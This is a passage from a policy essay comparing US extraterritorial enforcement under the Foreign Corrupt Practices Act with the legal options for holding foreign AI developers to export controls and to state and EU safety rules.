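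*SEC v. Straub*, a 2013 New York case, may look like a contrary ruling. The SEC sued executives of Magyar Telekom, a Hungarian telephone company, for allegedly bribing Macedonian officials through a Greek intermediary. The executives worked abroad, but some of their emails passed through or were stored on US servers. Judge Richard Sullivan held that this was enough, at that early stage, to allege the use of interstate commerce, and that the SEC did not have to show that the executives knew what route their emails would take.

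The difference is that Magyar Telekom was listed in New York. The SEC sued under the provision for issuers, which also covers their officers and employees and does not require anyone to be in the United States. An email that passes through Virginia can therefore supply the last element of a case against a listed company's executive, though under the reading in Patel it would not help a case against a company with no US listing.

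Sullivan also held that it was fair to make the executives answer in a New York court, because their alleged conduct was "designed to violate United States securities regulations". Soon afterwards, in *SEC v. Sharef*, another judge in the same court dismissed the case against Herbert Steffen, a 74-year-old former executive in the Argentine business of a listed German manufacturer. Steffen had allegedly encouraged a colleague to authorise bribes, but he had no part in the false SEC filings that concealed them, whereas the executives in *Straub* had allegedly signed off on false filings. A company's US listing therefore does not make everyone who works for it answerable in a US court.

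### Balt in 2026

In March 2026 the Justice Department declined to prosecute Balt SAS, a French medical device company that had bribed a doctor at a public hospital in Reims so that the hospital would buy its coils for treating brain aneurysms. The case involved neither a listing nor a clearing payment. The bribes came to about $602,000 between 2017 and 2023 (Willkie, *DOJ declines to prosecute medical device company Balt for FCPA violations*, 2026). Balt had reported them itself, and it agreed to give up about $1.2 million in profits (US Department of Justice, *Justice Department Resolves Foreign Bribery Investigation with Balt SAS*, 2026).

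The French company Balt allegedly bribed a French doctor in France, but the US Department of Justice's indictment of two individuals, *United States of America v. David Ferrera and Marc Tilman* (2026), describes the American links. Balt had bought a California company in 2016, and that subsidiary, incorporated in Delaware, was a domestic concern under the FCPA. David Ferrera, one of its senior executives, was a US citizen living in California. According to the indictment, the subsidiary sent the bribe money from its US bank account to a consulting firm in Belgium, in wires of €20,000 to €38,500, and the firm's owner, Marc Tilman, passed money on to the doctor. The indictment gives the amounts in euros, so the case doesn't depend on anyone having used dollars.

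Tilman is Belgian, and prosecutors seem to have been careful about how they charged him. They describe him as an agent of the American subsidiary, which paid him as a consultant. That is a closer relationship than Hoskins had with Alstom Power. They also allege that he was in the United States in December 2019 when he emailed an accountant asking for two invoices to the subsidiary. This lets them argue that he acted on US territory even under the strict reading in Patel.

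Prosecutors did not describe Balt SAS, the French parent, as an issuer, and they gave no separate ground for jurisdiction over it when they announced the declination. They didn't need one, because Balt had come forward and was not contesting anything.

France also penalised the same conduct. Its financial prosecutor settled with the American subsidiary for €1,765,493, after deducting €1,168,861 for profits given up in the United States, according to the Parquet national financier's *Communiqué de presse du procureur de la République financier* (2026). The French settlement also covered payments to a doctor at a private Belgian hospital, which the American settlement left out because he was not a foreign official, according to DLA Piper's *US–French coordination in anti-corruption enforcement* (2026).

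Ferrera and Tilman have not been convicted of anything. MLex's *Former Balt exec can't compel US to hand over French documents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 prosecutors were opposing the former executive's request for documents from the French investigation. If the case goes to trial, a court may have to decide whether Tilman was an agent.

### Statute, rulings and settlements

The authority behind these forms of reach varies a good deal:

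| Who or what US law reaches | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A foreign company's accounts while it is an issuer | Statute |
| Bribery by an issuer that uses interstate commerce | Statute |
| US subsidiaries and US citizens, wherever they act | Statute |
| Foreigners who further a bribe while physically in the United States | Statute |
| Foreign agents of American companies | Statute, but the Second Circuit requires real control |
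| A listed company's executive whose emails merely pass through US servers | One trial court ruling (Straub) |
| Money laundering through a US correspondent bank | Statute and several court rulings |
| Foreign conspirators abroad who belong to no covered class | Settlements; the Second Circuit has rejected it and the Fifth has not decided |
| Bribery by an unlisted foreign company whose only US link is a cleared dollar payment | Settlements and official guidance |

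The last row matters most for foreign AI developers, since many have no US listing or subsidiary but may well use dollars. The FCPA is a weaker legal precedent for that row than for any other.

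## Did enforcement against foreign companies change what they and their governments did?

Foreign companies nearly always settle FCPA cases. The settlements alarmed some governments, especially France's, which changed its law partly in response. The evidence that the settlements led other countries to prosecute more bribery is much weaker. Since 2025, the United States has cut back its own enforcement.

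### Why foreign companies settle

A criminal case in the United States is more dangerous for a company than one in most other countries. US law can hold a company responsible for the crimes of any employee or agent, whereas in many countries it is responsible only for those of senior managers. *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* (Brewster 2025) explains that the fines can also be far higher and that a company may lose the right to bid for government contracts. Losing that right might be worse than the fine for a company that sells aircraft or power stations to governments.

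An indictment can also damage a company before any verdict. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years later, but by then little of the firm remained.

Prosecutors can let a company avoid conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement, and judges have little power over its terms. Under Justice Department policy, a company that reports itself can get up to 75 percent off its fine, or avoid prosecution altogether. Cooperation helps even when a company has to plead guilty. The German conglomerate Siemens made more than $805 million in corrupt payments, and US sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of up to $2.7 billion. In 2008 it paid $800 million each to the United States and Germany, and the parent company pleaded guilty only to accounting offences. Alstom refused to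 cooperate for years and got no such leniency.

The main reason for a company not to come forward is that other countries may then punish it for the same bribes, which international law does not generally prohibit. The American companies KBR and Halliburton paid US authorities $579 million over Nigerian bribes that also involved JGC and Technip, and KBR then paid Nigeria another $35 million. Companies therefore have good reason to want a single settlement that includes every interested prosecutor.

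All this pressure depends on what a company stands to lose. A company has much less reason to settle if it has no American contracts or assets and its executives can avoid travelling to countries that might extradite them.

### From an American law to a treaty

For the FCPA's first two decades, American companies complained that it put them at a disadvantage. Their foreign competitors faced no similar law, and until the early 1990s many governments let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. US officials brought few cases, partly because they worried about harming American business. Some American companies wanted international rules that would bind their rivals too, and helped create them, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016).

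The result was the Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Thirty-four states signed it in 1997, and it took effect in 1999. Countries that join the convention must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials, and Article 5 forbids them to let national economic interests influence their prosecutions. There is no international prosecutor. Members review one another's enforcement and make nonbinding recommendations.

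The United States sought and won wording in the convention that would let several countries prosecute the same company, even if some had only a slight connection to the case. Congress implemented the convention in 1998 by extending the FCPA to foreigners who act on US territory.

The convention made it much easier to defend American cases against foreign companies, because the companies' own governments had agreed that foreign bribery was a crime. No such treaty supports US controls on AI chips.

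Most of the other signatories did little at first. By the end of 2008, only ten of the other 33 had completed even one foreign bribery case (Acorn and Allen, 2021, *Transnational Legal Spillover?*). The other signatories generally let the United States prosecute their companies instead.

In 2006, Tony Blair's government ended an investigation by Britain's Serious Fraud Office into alleged payments by the British arms maker BAE to Saudi officials, citing national security. The United States then opened its own investigation of BAE, and the Serious Fraud Office began a new one into the company's dealings in Tanzania. BAE eventually pleaded guilty in both countries, though not to bribery, and paid $400 million in the United States and $50 million in Britain.

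### Did other countries start to enforce their own laws?

The BAE case suggests that an American prosecution can push a reluctant government to act. Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, tested whether this happened more generally. They followed the convention's original signatories from 1998 to 2008. After allowing for other differences between countries, they examined whether a country was more likely to enforce its foreign bribery law for the first time once the United States had prosecuted one of that country's companies.

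The odds of a country bringing its first foreign bribery case were about twenty times higher if it had experienced an American prosecution. Kaczmarek and Newman thought that such a prosecution made local companies aware of the risk, helped local prosecutors win resources, and gave opposition parties grounds to attack the government.

The finding soon became popular with FCPA supporters. Opinio Juris' *How to Jump Start Enforcement of Anti-Bribery Laws* (2012) treated it as a reason to prosecute more foreign companies. But multiplying the odds by twenty raises the probability by a smaller factor. If a country had a 2 percent chance of bringing its first case in a given year, the chance would rise to about 29 percent, not 40.

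The study also had more serious weaknesses. Few countries had brought a case by 2008, so the estimate was based on only a handful of events. The enforcement data came from unofficial reports by the campaign group Transparency International. And because the study stopped following each country after its first case, it treated Germany, which went on to bring cases nearly every year, much like Hungary, whose cases all came from the Magyar Telekom investigation.

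An American case could also plausibly come before a local one without causing it. German and British companies do a lot of business in corrupt countries, so they are more likely to pay bribes that both American and local prosecutors discover.

Acorn and Allen reran the test on 29 countries with official OECD data up to 2018. They counted later cases as well as first ones, and added a measure of each country's exports to corrupt countries. The effect shrank at each step:

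| Test | Likelihood of a home case after a US case, multiplied by | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Kaczmarek and Newman, first case only | 21 | Yes |
| Acorn and Allen, first case only, newer data | 4.5 | Yes |
| The same with later cases included | 2.9 for a first case, 1.8 for later ones | First case only |
| The same with exports to corrupt countries included | 1.6 for a first case, 1.2 for later ones | No |

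Exports to corrupt countries predicted enforcement well.

The last row removes most of the support for the claim that one American prosecution makes a country twenty times likelier to act, but I would not read it as proof that American cases had no effect. Its margin of error is wide, and for a first case the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 4.5 times. The study also counts only the years in which a country finished a case, so it would miss a government that passed a better law or took over a larger share of a joint settlement.

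Some evidence suggests that laws of this kind change companies' behaviour. Britain's Bribery Act of 2010 covers foreign companies that do business in Britain. Sanseverino's *The Impact of Anticorruption Laws* found that American companies covered by the Act reduced their business in highly corrupt countries, compared with American companies it did not cover. These companies were already subject to the FCPA, so a second enforcer seems to have made a difference. However, reducing business in corrupt countries does not show that companies stopped bribing, and a competitor that neither law covers may take over the business and pay the bribes itself.

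### How France responded

France first tried to keep American investigators out. It passed its blocking statute in 1968 to protect shipping companies and broadened it in 1980. This was the law that limited what Total could send to US authorities. French prosecutors hardly ever charged anyone with breaking it, and in 1987 the US Supreme Court held that the statute did not prevent American courts from ordering French companies to produce evidence. The law still had some value in negotiations, but it did not protect companies from prosecution.

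The Alstom case caused much more anger than Total's. US agents arrested Frédéric Pierucci at a New York airport in April 2013. He was a French executive at Alstom and had previously worked for its Connecticut subsidiary. That summer he pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe Indonesian officials. He spent 14 months in US custody before his release on bail, and later returned to prison to serve the rest of his sentence.

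During the case, Alstom agreed to sell most of its power business to its American rival General Electric. Pierucci argued in a 2019 book, *The American Trap*, that prosecutors had used him as a hostage to pressure the company. Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, said he believed Alstom's chief executive had sold the business to avoid being prosecuted himself. A parliamentary inquiry did not conclude that the Americans had acted in bad faith, but it warned that foreign prosecutions could weaken French companies.

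In December 2016 France passed an anti-corruption law known as Sapin II. It created an anti-corruption agency and required large companies to run compliance programmes. It also let prosecutors settle with a company without a conviction, much as American prosecutors do.

French multinationals welcomed the tougher law. Brewster quotes the French writer Olivia Dufour, who explained that companies accepted it "to avoid the risk of proceedings in the United States". Her explanation is better evidence of American influence than the timing alone, because it gives the companies' motive. France had also faced international criticism for doing so little about foreign bribery, so American enforcement was not the only influence.

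The new law soon changed who collected the penalties. In 2018 the French bank Société Générale settled with France and the United States over bribes in Libya. The United States set a penalty of $585 million and let France collect half. A French agency, rather than an American monitor, supervised the bank's reforms.

Two years later the aircraft maker Airbus settled with France, Britain and the United States for a total of $3.9 billion. American prosecutors set their bribery penalty at about $2.09 billion but credited Airbus for nearly $1.8 billion that it paid to France, which had collected almost nothing in Total's case. The United States kept $294.5 million.

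France got a larger role by becoming more like the United States. Brewster describes critics who regret this, because it leaves countries less room to try other ways of fighting corruption. And the United States did not give up its claim to take part. Airbus had no US listing, and its home governments were already pursuing it, yet American prosecutors still insisted on a settlement of their own. (They had a firmer basis for a separate charge, that Airbus had made false disclosures to the US government about its arms sales.)

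### Did the law serve American business?

The French suspected that the United States used bribery law to weaken rivals of American companies. Foreign companies account for nine of the ten largest FCPA penalties, and one study of cases from 1978 to 2018 found that the average penalty for an American company was less than a third of the average for a foreign one.

The same study found that American companies were the defendants in 65 percent of cases, so the United States did not spare them. The difference in penalties may have causes other than bias. American companies have been subject to the law for longer, and they may have better controls and be quicker to report themselves. Foreign companies may also have paid larger bribes. Brewster thinks these explanations are plausible but does not rule out bias, and averages like these cannot show whether it played a part.

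The Alstom affair does not show a plan to help General Electric either. The investigation began in 2010, years before the sale, and Siemens and Mitsubishi were also interested in buying. But Alstom was already short of money and expected a fine of close to $1 billion. General Electric may have had an advantage because it understood the American legal risk better and could advise Alstom on dealing with prosecutors. American enforcement could therefore help an American buyer even if no prosecutor intended it.

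US interests also played a part. Slawotsky notes that Congress passed the FCPA partly because it feared that corporate bribery abroad was damaging the United States in the Cold War. Later, officials openly said that they prosecuted foreign companies to stop them from gaining an unfair advantage. I think that aim is defensible as long as prosecutors treat American companies the same way.

### The 2025 pause and what followed

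On 10 February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new FCPA cases for 180 days, review existing ones and write new guidelines. He said in the order that FCPA enforcement was hurting American companies. The order did not change the law or impose any duties on the SEC. Arnold & Porter's *President Trump Presses Pause on FCPA Enforcement* (2025) warned clients that bribery was still illegal.

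The new guidelines came on 9 June 2025. They tell prosecutors to consider whether:

- the bribery is linked to drug cartels or other international criminal groups;
- it cost identifiable American companies business;
- it threatens national security, for example through control of ports or critical minerals;
- it is serious misconduct, as opposed to small payments to speed up routine work.

The guidelines say that a company's nationality will not decide who gets prosecuted. Brewster argues that they will lead mainly to cases against foreign companies and that they violate Article 5 of the OECD Convention, which bars national economic interest from influencing prosecutions. The argument looks strong to me, since preventing harm to American competitors is plainly a national economic interest. The guidelines come close to adopting as policy what French critics had accused the United States of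 doing in secret.

The department also halved its number of FCPA lawyers. By March 2026, *A Year Later* (Nephew 2026) had concluded that the pause and staff cuts had weakened US enforcement.

Enforcement has continued. In November 2025 Tigo Guatemala, a subsidiary of the Luxembourg telecoms group Millicom, agreed to pay about $118 million. The Balt case followed in March 2026, and in July an agricultural company agreed to pay $10 million (Appel 2026, *Ag company pays $10M and overhauls compliance under DOJ agreement*). These sums are much smaller than the largest settlements of the 2010s.

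Several of the recent cases against individuals began long before the pause. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) lists two guilty pleas that month. One was by a former sales manager at BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company that settled in 2012. The other concerned contracts with Brazil's state mint dating back to 2008, and prosecutors had filed their complaint in 2022. A judge also upheld a jury's August verdict against a former investment banker over bribes in Ghana. Prosecutors are still finishing old cases, but we can infer little from them about how many new ones are being started.

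Brewster expected foreign governments to stop cooperating if they thought the United States was singling out their companies. The Balt case is a small counterexample, since French and American authorities worked together on it. But it involved an American subsidiary and an American executive, so France had less reason to see it as an attack on a French company.

European governments have taken some steps to fill the gap. Prosecutors from Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint anti-corruption taskforce in March 2025. A new EU directive, in force since mid-2026, gives member states common definitions of corruption offences and stronger rules on penalties and time limits (Eurojust, *Note on Directive (EU) 2026/1021 on Combatting Corruption*, 2026). The United States is withdrawing further, and in September 2026 it gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption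 monitoring body in January 2027 (Giufrè, *Can the EU replace the U.S. in GRECO?*, 2026).

Europe does not yet appear to have replaced American enforcement. In *Anti-corruption gaps are leaving democracy in Europe exposed*, Transparency International complained in September 2026 that too many European countries still fail to enforce their anti-corruption laws. A similar gap appeared in the OECD Convention's first decade, when nearly all its members had passed suitable laws but most brought no cases. French companies supported tougher enforcement at home largely because they feared American prosecutors, so their support may weaken if that fear fades.

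## What AI rules could the United States enforce against a foreign developer?

The FCPA forbids both American and foreign companies from bribing foreign officials to win business. US law defines no equivalent offence for AI. In December 2026, federal rules kept advanced chips from some foreign developers. California required the largest developers to publish safety information, and New York was about to do the same. But neither federal law nor these state laws made it illegal to release an unsafe frontier model (one of the most powerful general-purpose models).

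### Access, information and conduct

Rules that a government might want to enforce against AI developers fall into three classes.

**Access rules** deny a developer chips or computing time. The duty falls mostly on suppliers, so officials don't need the developer's cooperation. To prove a breach, they must show where the chips went or who used them.

**Information rules** require a developer to disclose what its models can do, how it tested them and what has gone wrong. Regulators in another country can easily tell when a report is missing, but it is much harder for them to detect a false one.

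**Conduct rules** govern how a developer builds, tests or releases a model. One such rule could ban the release of any model that gives expert help with biological weapons. Conduct rules correspond to the FCPA's ban on bribery, and they are the hardest to enforce abroad because officials need both a safety standard and evidence from inside the company.

| Class | Main US rules in December 2026 | Who must comply | Do US developers face the same rule? |
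|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Export controls on AI chips | Suppliers, and anyone who resells or moves the chips | No, if they use the chips at home |
| Information | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Developers of very large models | Yes |
| Conduct | No binding rule; the White House Accord is voluntary | Six American companies have signed | Only as a promise |

The FCPA contains a conduct rule and information rules. The information rules were easier to apply to Total because they did not depend on the New York wire. An AI law could likewise punish a developer for lying about its safety tests, even if Congress could not agree on which tests to require.

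### Why chip controls are not safety rules

Export controls are the most developed of these rules, but they depend largely on where a company and its parent have their headquarters. A Chinese developer cannot qualify for the best American chips by testing its models more carefully, and an American developer with poor safety practices can buy them at home without a licence. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, by contrast, Total could have avoided its penalty by not paying bribes.

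Chip controls may slow a foreign developer down, but they give it no reason to behave differently. Neither does the November 2026 rule on remote access. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. To influence how foreign developers build their models, the United States would have to make access to chips and remote computing depend on the developers' conduct.

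### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is any "person" who has trained one or started to. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year are large frontier developers and have extra duties.

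A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident involving the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. To count, the incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

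SB 53's rules are mainly about information. They also regulate conduct to a modest degree, because a large developer must by law follow the framework it writes for itself. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, much as the FCPA bans false accounting records.

It is not entirely clear whether SB 53 covers foreign developers. Its literal wording includes a company in Hangzhou that has never had a Californian customer, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. The US Constitution also requires some connection between a defendant and the state whose court hears the case. A foreign company that sells its model to Californians probably has that connection. This is much less certain for a company that only puts its model online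 for anyone to download.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of California's definitions. Its scope is narrower, since the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could help the Act survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts state interference with trade beyond the state's borders.

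New York also requires large developers to register. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, they must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. This is the closest parallel in American AI law to Total's registration with the SEC, because in both cases a foreign company accepts published duties in return for entering a market.

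The penalties are small by FCPA standards. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By comparison, the French oil company Total paid $398.2 million to settle its FCPA case.

Proving a violation could also be difficult. California's attorney general would have to show that a foreign developer used more than 10²⁶ operations, and the records might all be in China. The legislature seems to have seen this problem, because when the state's technology department reviews SB 53's definitions each year, it must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers.

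The version of New York's law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 included a conduct rule, which prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required annual independent audits. Cooley reports that the amendments she signed in March 2026 removed both requirements before they took effect. The amendments also dropped coverage of models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a more powerful one. A foreign developer that distils an American model using fewer than 10²⁶ operations of its own would therefore fall outside the law.

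Congress may override both states' AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would suspend state AI laws for three years. A Senate draft from September would also override them, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Senate draft would therefore give the United States a binding conduct rule to enforce.

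### Voluntary federal commitments

The federal government has so far relied on promises from American companies. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order on 2 June led to a broader voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The administration had not published the framework by September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to release it.

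On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
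2. an internal team that checks these controls;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors.

The Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. (A company that lied to customers or investors about its audits might still face a fraud or deception case.)

No foreign developer has signed, and it would be odd for the United States to punish one for breaking a promise it never made. Congress could pass a conduct rule that applied only to foreigners, since no general principle of US law requires it to regulate Americans first. But when the United States held Total to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, American officials could tell France that the same standard had applied to American companies since 1977. They would have no such defense if a foreign developer had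 to pass a safety test that its American rivals were free to skip.

The Accord might eventually lead to such a standard. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the Accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". If Congress required the four layers, it could extend them to foreign companies.

### How the EU covers foreign developers

The European Union already has binding rules on information and conduct that apply to foreign developers. The EU AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Article 2). A company that supplies a model for free can also be covered if it does so as part of a commercial activity. Most foreign providers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU, though the Act exempts some open-source models.

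The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The same duties apply to European developers such as Mistral.

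The European Commission can fine a provider that breaches the rules on general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the AI practices that the Act bans outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, the maximum is 7 percent or €35 million. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order a provider to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the market.

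The EU bases its jurisdiction on the sale or supply itself, so it doesn't need a stock listing or a payment through a European bank. This basis is also simpler to justify than the correspondent-bank theory, because a company generally knows which markets it is entering. But the EU has little leverage over a developer that has no European assets and doesn't want European customers. Congress could use the same basis, but its law would have the same limitation.

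### The conditions on chip sales to China

The United States could use chip licences to enforce rules on some foreign developers that don't need American customers. In January 2026, for example, BIS relaxed its policy on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its default had been to refuse licences for these chips, but it now said it would decide case by case for some of them if the exporter met a list of conditions.

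The change covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800.

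Several conditions protected American supply. An exporter had to certify that its sales would not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau also could not exceed half of the total shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

An independent American laboratory also had to test a sample of chips from every shipment to confirm that they were no more powerful than the exporter claimed, but nobody had to test the models that Chinese developers would train on those chips.

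Other conditions did apply after delivery. The Chinese buyer had to screen its customers to keep military users and companies on the Entity List from using the chips remotely. The exporter had to give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rented out computing power, the exporter had to verify that neither the buyer nor its customers would transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agreed. Weights are the numerical settings a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

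The last condition comes closest to a rule about a foreign developer's conduct. Taken literally, it would prevent a Chinese company that trained a model on rented H200s from publishing the weights openly, because the company could not name the recipients in advance. BIS may not have intended this, since the condition appears among measures to keep the chips from military users. Still, the condition shows that a chip licence can restrict what a developer does with a finished model.

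Enforcement depends on information that the Chinese buyer gives the American exporter, which the exporter then certifies to BIS. BIS planned to check the certifications routinely, but it cannot inspect a data center in China without Chinese consent. It can penalize an exporter that lied and refuse further licenses, but it has much less power over a buyer that already has enough chips and later breaks its commitments.

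### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried a much broader bargain in its last days. BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries and companies.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as giving those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations" access to chips and models. Approved data center operators would have had to meet baseline security standards from January 2026. These standards were mainly meant to protect chips and weights from theft or misuse, and did not test whether a model was dangerous.

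The rule also created the first export controls on model weights. According to JD Supra, they applied worldwide to closed weights, which are weights the developer has not published. A government could block the export of such weights, as it can with a missile part, but weights are computer files and much easier to copy.

BIS never enforced the rule. American companies and allied governments objected to it, and on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace it. BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports. On 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting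 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

So there is no evidence on whether foreign companies would have complied with the conditions in exchange for chips. But the objections suggest that allies dislike having to meet conditions for chips they could previously buy freely. China had no such access to lose in January 2026, which may be why BIS could attach so many conditions to its offer.

### Could BIS legally demand safety measures?

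BIS based its January 2026 policy on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which doesn't mention AI safety. There are respectable arguments on both sides about whether ECRA would let BIS require a foreign buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

The Export Control Reform Act supports attaching AI rules to export licences in several ways. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require licences and take other actions necessary to carry out the Act, and agencies routinely attach conditions to licences. The Act's stated policy aims include keeping American items from contributing to weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or disable a power grid fits those aims well. The policy also permits controls on the very broad ground that they significantly further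 US foreign policy.

BIS might also never have to defend the condition in court. ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary judicial review, and an exporter that wants a licence has little reason to sue the agency that grants it. Similarly, the government's broadest theories under the FCPA lasted for years because companies settled.

The main argument against such a condition is that ECRA controls items, regardless of who handles them. Its separate power over people's activities applies only to Americans and only in listed fields, such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and support for foreign military intelligence. Congress considered how far to regulate activities and chose narrow limits, which BIS would arguably be evading if it used a chip licence to supervise a foreign company's research.

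The government could reply that it is regulating only the sale, and that the buyer is free to refuse the chips. This argument is convincing if the condition covers only models trained on those chips, but much less so if the buyer must also test models it trains on Huawei chips.

ECRA's policy statement says officials should use export controls only to the extent necessary. The lack of a domestic conduct rule is a weakness here, because if untested models threaten American security, it is hard to explain why American developers, which have far more chips, may release them. A foreign government could make the same argument at the World Trade Organization if it doubted that the security concern was genuine.

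The Supreme Court has also become wary of agencies that claim large new powers under generally worded laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it required clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) it held that an emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. The government would argue that licensing sensitive technology is a traditional security function, and judges may well accept that argument for a modest condition.

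A requirement to secure model weights, or to test whether models trained on the licensed chips can help with weapons and cyberattacks, seems likely to fall within the Act. A general duty to develop AI safely would probably need new legislation.

BIS would still have to decide what counts as passing. Its existing conditions rely on things that are fairly easy to define, such as a chip's performance or a customer's name, and there is no comparable measure of a model's safety. It could avoid part of the problem by requiring the buyer to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is roughly what California's SB 53 already requires of American developers.

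## How do US export rules follow AI chips abroad?

TSMC makes most American-designed AI chips in Taiwan, and a seller can ship them directly to a buyer in Malaysia. BIS can require a licence for that sale, even if the chips never enter the United States, under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology. In June 2026 US authorities used the same rule to penalise the German company Bosch for selling foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei. The Bosch case is the export control case most like Total's, but US jurisdiction came from the equipment used to make the products rather than from a stock listing or a bank transfer.

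### The three conditions

The FDPR is really a family of rules. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out twelve versions, for everything from satellites to goods bound for Russia. Each has three conditions:

1. The foreign-made item is of a kind that the version covers. Some versions cover only items on the US control list, while others cover anything.
2. Certain US technology or software lies behind it. Either the item is the immediate product of that technology, or it comes from a factory with an essential piece of equipment that is.
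3. The item is going to a place, buyer or use that the version names.

An item that meets all three is subject to the EAR. The seller must then work out whether the particular sale needs a licence.

The second condition covers much of modern manufacturing. Essential equipment includes testing equipment, according to BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, and BIS counts any listed equipment used at any stage of production. The equipment can itself be foreign. If a Dutch company builds a machine with certain American technology, and a German factory uses it to make a sensor, the sensor can meet the condition even if it contains nothing American.

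A different rule, the *de minimis* rule, brings a foreign product under the EAR if controlled US parts or software make up more than a set share of its value, often 25 percent. Bosch confused the two rules, which is easy to do.

### An AI chip made in Taiwan

If a British company designs an AI chip, has TSMC make it in Taiwan, and sells it to a data center in Malaysia, the relevant US export rule is the advanced computing rule, section 734.9(h).

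A chip must first be powerful enough to be on the control list. A total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 is enough, and Nvidia's H200 has more than three times that.

The chip also meets the second condition, because TSMC's factories rely on American equipment. If the British company designed it with American software, that alone might be enough.

The third condition now covers every destination, so the chip is subject to the EAR wherever it goes. The advanced computing rule used to cover only certain groups of countries, but BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* changed the wording in January 2025 to cover chips "destined to any location worldwide". BIS rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept this part, as Morrison Foerster notes.

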